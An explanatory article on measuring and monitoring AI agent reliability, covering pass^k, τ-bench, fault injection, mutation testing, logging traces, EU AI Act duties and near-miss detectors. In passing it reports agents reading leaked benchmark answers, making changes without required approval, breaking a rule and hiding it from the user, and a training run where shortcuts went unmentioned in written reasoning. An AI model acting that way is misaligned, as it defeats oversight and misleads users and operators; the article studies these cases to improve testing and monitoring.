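An erratic agent that has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt at any task gets eight attempts in a row right with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A predictable agent that succeeds in all eight attempts on nine tasks in ten, and in none on the rest, has a 0.9 chance of success both on a single attempt and on eight in a row.

The last row is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If $p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

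$$\frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}.$$

A task contributes 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. The erratic agent has a success rate of 0.9 on every task, so each task contributes $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the success rate. With few runs, the measure tends to overstate consistency because the runs can agree by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average.

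pass^k was introduced by the same lead author as *ReAct*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average these estimates over all tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k test runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on a task, only 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power gives 43%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, the shortcut would average 55% over many ten-run tests, while counting sets would average the correct 43%.

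*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that one run must not affect the next. If the first run refunds C2, the second will find C2 already refunded, so the tester has to restore the database between runs.

### Customer service in τ-bench

In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model. The agent can read and change a database and has to follow a written company policy. The original version had 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer the required figures.

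An agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k can't be lower than the average success rate raised to the power k, and that a large gap between the two means runs of the same task are not independent draws from one overall rate. GPT-4o was therefore between the predictable agent and the erratic one, and it solved some tasks nearly every time.

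*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from capability. For k = 8, the ratio is 1 for the predictable agent, 0.48 for the erratic one and about 0.41 for GPT-4o on the shop tasks.

Comparing databases is fast and leaves little room for opinion, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires. An agent that refunded C2 without opening its record would also pass, whereas SafeActBench checks the evidence as well. In τ²-bench, a later version, the correct solution to two dozen airline tasks changes nothing in the database. *Veritas* (2026) notes that the check can't distinguish a correct run on these tasks from one that does nothing. The original tasks also take only minutes, according to *Beyond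 pass@1* (2026), so they reveal little about drift over long runs.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues combined τ-bench with GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They calculated twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more reliable agent.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
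| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much remains when data formats and field names change |
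| Robustness | Prompt | How much remains when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that states 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
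| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, they made tools fail, changed data formats, or gave the agent one of five rephrasings of the task, with typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the runs for violations, such as opening an account without verifying the customer's identity, so the safety scores depend on its judgement.

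The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing in for predictability. Safety has a separate score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

The severity of a failure matters, but a pass-or-fail score counts all failures equally. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists τ-bench runs in which one agent refunded $200 to a customer who was due $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

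### What the tests found

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers publish their results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, even with deliberate randomness turned off in the models that allowed it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the tracker, one agent with an accuracy of 27.6% scored 0.76 for consistency, while the most accurate agent scored 0.77. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

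Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most models. Rephrasing the request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different search. In τ-bench, a rephrased request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls.

Calibration improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude family, but agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so a company couldn't use that agent's confidence to decide which refunds to send to a clerk.

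Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were mild. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

In Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, so the findings may not apply to the best current agents.

The final version of the study also fixed two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, which made agents look less consistent than they were. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file in their working directory or in copies of the test online, so the researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that hosted the copies.

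The overall score is harder to interpret than the separate metrics. Robustness is already close to 1 for most models, which limits how fast the average can grow. The Brier score, by contrast, can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.35 at 20% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, even though it would be no better at predicting which tasks it would fail.

### Will capability bring reliability?

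As long as agents make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the predictable and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would be enough if it led to perfect accuracy, because a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could safely claim complete confidence. But they argue that agents are far from perfect accuracy and that benchmarks will keep getting harder.

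The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for a refund agent, since refunds don't get harder when benchmarks do. A refund agent has to be accurate enough that its remaining errors are tolerable. In *New Paper*, an article about an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the required accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone when the stakes are high. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

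They concede that extending the trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments didn't test it. If each step also took about as long as the last, an agent could spend years close to perfect reliability without reaching it. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task would have a pass^8 of 92% and would still get ten of every thousand refunds wrong.

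Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time isn't very useful, and an agent that knows several routes to a goal may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. The researchers answer that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. A company could require its refund agent to reach the same outcome every time but let it read the refund policy before or after it opens C2's order. However, a developer can also choose the weights that make its own product look best.

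### Injecting faults and changing details

Fault injection means making a tool fail on purpose to see how the agent copes. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections made up 90% of the faults, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

The published outline of the code suggests that agents saw few of these faults. When a fault occurs, the harness itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls would return a fault to the agent. If the experiments followed this outline, the high scores are weak evidence of how agents cope with frequent failures. Most of these faults also produce an obvious error, unlike the plausible false results that agents often adopted in the experiment with corrupted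 tools.

Perturbation means changing a detail that shouldn't affect the outcome. In τ-bench, the researchers renamed the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and rewrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For the refund, a tester could rename the charge ID field or have the customer write "u billed me 2x, pls fix". The correct outcome stays the same, so the tester can reuse the answer key.

A good test also includes changes that should affect the outcome, such as editing the records so that C2 belongs to a real second order. An agent that handles every rephrasing but still refunds C2 after that edit is probably not using the order records.

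### Testing the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests would catch a fault. A tester makes a copy of the system with one small fault in it, called a mutant, and runs the existing tests on it. If the results differ from those of the original, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they don't, the tests could also miss a real fault of the same kind.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten systems in which several agents divide the work. In an airline system, for example, one agent answers questions, another changes seat bookings, and a rule forbids the first to change seats. The researchers introduced 14 kinds of fault, such as removing a handoff between agents, breaking a tool or lifting a prohibition. They made 1,084 faulty versions, or mutants, and ran the agents 29,601 times. Because agents vary from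 run to run, they repeated each test three times and used the majority result.

In 177 mutants, an agent could make a call that the original rules forbade. A test set modelled on ordinary task-success benchmarks caught only 50.3% of these mutants. The best of the three simple test sets, which was modelled on a developer's quick checks, caught 55.9%. Lifting a prohibition doesn't break any ordinary task, so tests of those tasks reveal the fault only if the agent happens to make a forbidden call.

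A fourth set, which also prompted agents to make each forbidden call, caught all 177 mutants. This result was guaranteed because the researchers counted only mutants that this set could catch. The three simple sets also only roughly imitated what developers do, and all the agents used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose someone accidentally deletes its rule against refunding charges more than 90 days old. A hundred tests with recent duplicate charges would still pass. To catch the mistake, the tests must include a customer who asks for a refund of a charge more than 90 days old.

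### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also mark an agent as failing when it answered correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the flights the customer was cancelling.

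Such errors are common in the original τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks before they learned of the earlier audit, and flagged 25. Of these, nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 20 faulty tasks and 21 sound ones, and disagreed on the other nine.

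Across 13 agents, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. These figures imply that agents passed a flawed task five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), removing tasks with wrong answer keys had a smaller effect, raising the pass^5 of an ordinary tool-calling agent using GPT-4o from 20.0% to 29.4%.

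Some of the increase may come from how Kirgis and colleagues searched for errors. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their automated checklist covered only failed runs, so they would have missed an answer key that accepts a wrong result. Such errors can matter just as much, as in the database benchmark whose success rate fell sharply after researchers corrected its labels.

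A faulty answer key can lower some reliability metrics and raise others. If the key makes a task impossible to pass, every run fails, so pass^k is zero but outcome consistency is perfect. An agent that correctly believes it solved the task also looks overconfident, because the key marks its answer wrong. These effects probably help explain why accuracy and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, while consistency did not reliably improve.

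Agents with similar scores on sound tasks can still differ in how often they break company policy. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Testing for rare harm

Harm that happens in only some runs is easy to miss. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, with 2,128 runs in total. He compared the whole database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes. No model did damage in every run of any task. Across 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the main sample, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time.

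In one task, an agent must not make a change until an advisory board approves it. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

Measured reliability also depends on how the tester checks for damage. On the same task, three other models did damage in 20 runs, and the software's own checks passed 18 of them because they covered only the fields named in the goal. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent, so these rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

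Rarer failures require far more runs. If each run independently causes harm with probability $p$, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. To support a claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to make this probability 5% or less:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
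|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total, instead of about 3,000, to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even that rate may be too high for a company that issues a thousand refunds a day, since it could mean almost one wrong refund every day.

The runs must also cover the range of cases the agent will meet. Suppose one case in a thousand always goes wrong, and a tester picks 100 cases at random and runs each of them 30 times. The sample has a 90% chance of containing no bad case, and then all 3,000 runs are clean. For failures that depend on the case, 100 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 3%, however often the tester repeats them. By the same reasoning, a perfect safety record on the 26 airline tasks would rule out only rates above about 11%.

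Testers can find faults faster by choosing difficult cases, but the failure rate on those cases doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary work. Test results also apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. A new model, prompt or tool can introduce new failures, and a company that can't afford another 3,000 test runs after every change has to rely partly on monitoring the live system.

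## What should be logged?

To monitor a live agent, a company needs a record of each run. This is usually a trace, a stored and time-stamped copy of the trajectory. A trace can have enough detail to reconstruct a refund, or too little to show which charge the agent opened.

### Traces and spans

A trace is made up of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or a database query, and has a name, a start time, an end time and a link to the span that contains it. The links turn the trace into a tree. A refund run might begin like this:

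```
invoke_agent refund-agent         10:00:00 – 10:01:15
    chat                          10:00:00 – 10:00:03
    execute_tool find_charges     10:00:03 – 10:00:04
        database query            10:00:03 – 10:00:04
    chat                          10:00:04 – 10:00:07
    execute_tool get_charge       10:00:07 – 10:00:08
    ...
```

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its activity. Shared names let a company combine traces from different agents and read them with the same tools.

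OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026) lists recent additions, including tool definitions in version 1.38 and a span for document retrieval in version 1.40. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the old name will miss newer traces. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, the repository still labelled the conventions as in development and had no official release.

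The version published before the move leaves out the most important details by default. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a tool span normally includes the tool's name and any error, but it includes the arguments and the result only if a developer turns them on. A default trace of the refund would show two `get_charge` calls before the `refund` call but no charge numbers, so it would look the same if the agent had opened C1 twice.

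### What to keep

The table lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct a run and whether the OpenTelemetry conventions had a field for each item on agent or tool spans.

| What to keep | What it can show | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and agent | Whether an update came before the failure | Yes |
| Instructions and messages the model saw | Which rules were in the context | Optional |
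| Tool definitions | How the tools were described to the model | Since version 1.38 |
| Exact arguments | Which charge and amount the agent requested | Optional |
| Raw results | What the agent could have known | Optional |
| Source and age of the data | Whether a result was out of date | Source only |
| Permissions | What the agent was able to do | None |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, and what they saw | None |
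| Receipts for actions | Whether the other system accepted the request | Only as part of the result |
| State afterwards | Whether the action had the intended effect | Only as the result of another call |

Companies can add their own fields for the missing items. Tool definitions are easy to forget because they look like code, but they are part of the model's prompt. If a developer changes a description from "amount in dollars" to "amount in cents", the agent may start refunding the wrong amounts even though its model and instructions haven't changed.

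The log also has to include any summary that replaced part of the context. In the OpenClaw inbox case, a copy of the summary and the instructions still in the context could have helped settle whether compaction caused the failure.

### A log of the refund

Here is a compact log of a refund in which the agent made every check. The full prompts would be in separate storage.

| Entry | Time | Event | Result | Source |
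|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Run starts for customer 8841 | Agent 2.4, dated model version, prompt 31, tool definitions 12; may refund up to $100 with approval | Harness |
| 2 | 10:00:03 | `find_charges(customer=8841)` | C1, C2 | Billing database, live |
| 3 | 10:00:07 | `get_charge(C1)` | Order A17, $49.99, paid 1 December | Billing database, live |
| 4 | 10:00:11 | `get_charge(C2)` | Order A17, $49.99, paid 1 December, record version 5 | Billing database, live |
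| 5 | 10:00:15 | `get_order(A17)` | Total $49.99 | Order database, live |
| 6 | 10:00:19 | `find_refunds(charge=C2)` | 0 rows | Billing database, live |
| 7 | 10:00:23 | `get_policy(refunds)` | Duplicates refundable for 90 days | Policy page, updated 3 November |
| 8 | 10:01:05 | Clerk 12 approves refunding $49.99 for C2 | Clerk saw entries 3–7 | Approval system |
| 9 | 10:01:06 | `refund(C2, 49.99, version=5, key=refund-C2)` | Accepted, R42 | Payment system |
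| 10 | 10:01:10 | `get_charge(C2)` | $49.99 refunded, R42, record version 6 | Billing database, live |
| 11 | 10:01:14 | `send_message(8841, text containing R42)` | Sent, M7 | Email system |

Entry 4 proves that the amount came from the right charge, because it records the amount for C2 before the refund. Entry 3 records the same amount, but for C1, and entry 10 comes too late to justify the refund.

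The exact query in entry 6 matters as well, because a search for the wrong identifier would also return zero rows.

An ordinary chat transcript would contain the customer's complaint and a reply saying that the agent had refunded $49.99 under the number R42. It would leave out the clerk's approval, the policy version, the payment system's response and all the lookups, so a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had opened C2.

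### Provenance records

Entry 4 is easy to find in a log of eleven lines, but much harder in a run with hundreds of calls. A provenance record makes the connection explicit by tying each fact to its source and to the item it describes. SafeActBench contains one, which Lin and colleagues call an Evidence Ledger. For this refund, a similar record could look like this:

| Fact | Item | Value | Source | Used for |
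|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | C1 | A17 | Entry 3 | Confirming the duplicate |
| Order | C2 | A17 | Entry 4 | Confirming the duplicate |
| Order total | A17 | $49.99 | Entry 5 | Confirming the duplicate |
| Earlier refunds | C2 | None | Entry 6 | Checking eligibility |
| Amount | C2 | $49.99 | Entry 4 | Refund in entry 9 |
| Refund number | Refund of C2 | R42 | Entry 9 | Message in entry 11 |
| Refund completed | R42 | Yes | Entry 10 | Message in entry 11 |

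The result of one action can be evidence for the next. The message can take its refund number from entry 9, but a valid-looking number from a different refund wouldn't count. Lin and colleagues also require a separate observation when a tool's reply doesn't confirm the new state. In entry 9, the payment system accepted the request but didn't confirm the refund, so the agent needs entry 10 before it tells the customer that the refund is complete.

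A harness can build much of this record automatically from the output of structured-data tools, because each result has fixed fields and an identifier. This is harder with web pages, because software has to work out which product or person a sentence is about and may get it wrong. The model shouldn't fill in the record from memory, because if it confused C1 with C2, the record would contain the same mistake.

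Someone also has to list the facts that a refund requires, as the researchers did for every case in their benchmark. Without that list, software can't detect a missing row. Even a complete record can't show that the billing system itself was right.

### Why a run is hard to repeat

When engineers rerun a failed case, the second run may go differently even with the same request, because models generate text partly at random. Setting a seed, a number that controls the random choices, doesn't fully solve this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

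The model may have changed too. A general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to different versions over time, so the conventions have separate fields for the model a company requested and the model that produced the response. Web pages also change, and after the first run, C2 has already been refunded.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in two. Rerunning such an agent once reveals little about what happened in the original run. If an agent skips a required check in 5% of runs, for example, engineers would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

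A harness can hold the data constant and prevent a second payment by returning the stored results instead of calling the real tools. This fails when the model makes a call that isn't in the log. For example, if the rerun tries to open C2 and the original run never did, there is no stored result to return. A database snapshot would fill that gap, but nobody can snapshot the whole web.

Starting from the decision in question is often more useful. Engineers can give the model the stored context from just before the refund and sample its next call a hundred times. If it issues the refund in 40 of them without having opened C2, the original mistake was probably not a fluke. This test requires the same model, which the provider may have retired, and the full context, including any reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. To establish what the agent did in the original run, the company has to rely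 on the trace and the records of the systems the agent used, because sampling measures only what the agent tends to do.

### Is the model's reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can store that text if the provider makes it available. The reasoning sometimes includes information that the agent leaves out of its final message. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that recognised a rule and a safe way to follow it in its reasoning, but broke the rule and concealed this from the user.

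But the reasoning can leave things out, and training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in hidden shortcuts.

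These figures come from one training run with an unusual error, so they don't show how often other models' reasoning is incomplete. However, a company that buys access to a model usually can't check whether its training included a similar penalty. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and the same advice applies to a company that trains its own agent.

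Written reasoning is therefore most useful as a lead. If an agent writes "C2 is probably a duplicate, no need to check", an investigator knows where to look, but if it writes "I have verified C2", the investigator still has to check the log for the lookup. Reasoning that doesn't mention a problem is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

An explanation the model gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it is new text written in response to a question, as the PocketOS agent's "confession" was. A log can include both kinds of text, but it should label them as the model's own statements and never use them as the source of a fact in the provenance record.

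### Cost, privacy and tampering

Logging every prompt in full is expensive because the harness sends the whole context again at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts add up to

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 1{,}275{,}000$$

tokens, although the run produced only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. The log can store each piece of text once and record which pieces each prompt contained.

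Companies also save money by keeping only a sample of the traces. A company that keeps a random 1% will have no trace of most wrong refunds. Keeping only the runs with errors would miss silent failures. A sensible compromise is to keep every run that contains a consequential action and sample the rest.

Privacy is the other reason OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default. Prompts and results can contain names, addresses and medical details, which engineers monitoring an agent's speed and uptime don't need to read. For production systems with sensitive or high-volume data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. The version published before the move did not yet define a common format for these references.

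The log can also expose passwords and access tokens. The request that deleted PocketOS's database contained a token with access to the whole account, and logging the full request would have stored another copy of the token. The harness should remove such secrets before it writes the entry, but still record which token the agent used and what access it gave.

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or an employee with something to hide, can edit it. The harness should write the log to a place where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. To make later edits visible, it can also chain the entries together with a hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if the text does:

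$$h_i = \text{hash}(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i).$$

If someone changes entry 4, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. The person could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as an auditor.

Deleting a customer's data to protect privacy would break a hash chain that includes the data itself, so the harness can chain a hash of the data instead. It should add a long random number to the data before hashing, since otherwise someone could recover a short value such as "$49.99" by hashing likely amounts. The company can then delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain.

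None of this shows that an entry was accurate when the harness wrote it, or that the harness logged every call. To check both, an investigator can compare the log with records the company doesn't control, such as the payment provider's list of refunds.

How long to keep a log depends on how long someone may need it. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that an organisation is legally responsible for its agent's outputs. A company may therefore want to keep its receipts and provenance records for as long as a customer can dispute a refund, but delete the full prompts sooner.

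### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. One group, listed in Annex III, includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The other is AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably be in neither group, but an agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness could count as high-risk.

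Three articles set out the main duties. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
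| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs for a suitable period, at least six months |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that let providers and deployers monitor it in use. It doesn't prescribe a format, mention approvals or tool arguments, or require protection against tampering. It specifies minimum log contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

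Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override Article 19's six-month minimum for keeping logs, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial law already requires. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26. Deployers must also report serious incidents to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities, which is difficult without a usable log.

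These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for the Annex III group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also set a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law is strict enough to limit some duties, which could include those in Articles 12 and 19. The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep any data the Office needs to check compliance for the systems it supervises directly.

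Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. A company that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Until then, a provider has to decide for itself which events a log must contain. A list of tool names without their arguments would be a poor basis for identifying risks.

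## How are failures found in the logs?

A company that issues a thousand refunds a day can't have people read the log of every run, but software can do much of the checking. Fixed rules take little compute and catch skipped lookups. Language models can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, but they make more mistakes, especially when finding the step where a run went wrong.

### Fixed rules and near misses

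A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

```
for every refund(x, amount):
    an earlier get_charge(x) returned this amount
    an earlier find_refunds(x) returned 0 rows
    an earlier get_policy(refunds) returned the current policy
```

The charge `x` must be the same throughout, so opening C1 doesn't count towards a refund of C2. The rule also checks what each lookup returned. In SafeActBench, agents that acted without a decisive record had nearly always called the tool that should have supplied it, so a rule that checked only for the call would have passed those runs.

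Rules like this can find near misses, which are runs that end in the right state even though the agent skipped a required check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for the airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench. A language model first turns the airline's written policy into guard code, a short program that decides whether a change is allowed. The detector then runs this code on every change the agent made. Whenever the code needs a fact, such as the date of a booking, the detector searches earlier in the trace for a call that supplied it.

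In one case, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellations within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and the benchmark records a success, even though the agent would also have cancelled the booking for a customer who lied.

Six models attempted 50 tasks four times each. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of the runs in which an agent changed something. Those runs include some that ended in the wrong state, so the share among successful changes was higher. The most common failure was moving a customer onto a flight without first checking its status. Models that broke the policy less often did not clearly have fewer near misses.

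The detector's accuracy depends on the quality of its code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code that searches the trace, the detector matched these labels exactly. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it, the detector found every near miss, but about 60% of its alarms were false.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) later counted individual changes instead of runs. In successful runs by a GPT-5.4 agent with no added safeguards, 25.4% of airline changes and 47.6% of retail changes lacked at least one required lookup. Because the counting method differs, these figures don't show that agents have become less careful.

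On telecom support tasks, the same test found no missing lookups. But when the researchers compared the traces with the full written procedure, only 28 of 79 successful runs had followed it. Many of the required steps were questions to the customer or actions on the customer's phone, which a rule about lookups doesn't cover.

A run can also break a policy even though every step passes the rules for single steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure. Suppose the refund agent may pay a customer up to $100 without approval. Three refunds of $49.99 to one customer each pass a check on single refunds, but they total $149.97. A rule that adds up refunds over the whole trace can catch this, but someone has to think of writing it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes violations that depend on facts the agent couldn't see.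 For example, if the fraud team has frozen the customer's account in a separate system, a rule needs access to that system to catch the refund.

*Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that automatically extracts rules from an agent's prompts and checks traces against them. It can't extract a rule that the company never wrote down.

### Language models as judges

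Some errors are hard to write rules for. In the *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests, fixed rules caught every call with an invented argument but none of the calls to the wrong tool. A language model that judged only the outcome caught 34% of each type of error, while one that examined the individual steps caught all errors of both types.

Rules and language-model judges can give different results even when they seem to measure the same thing. *AgentLTL* (2026) used one of each to check whether tool results supported the agent's answer in 1,917 traces. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but two methods that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09. The figures imply that about 2.5% of answers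 passed both checks, so the rule and the judge mostly accepted different answers. Only human labels could show which was right more often.

Judging gets harder when the model has to find every error in a long trace. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from GAIA and from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Eight models then had to find each error and name its type. The strictest score was joint accuracy, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes as the share of predicted errors that match an annotated one in both place and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest joint accuracy, with 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench.

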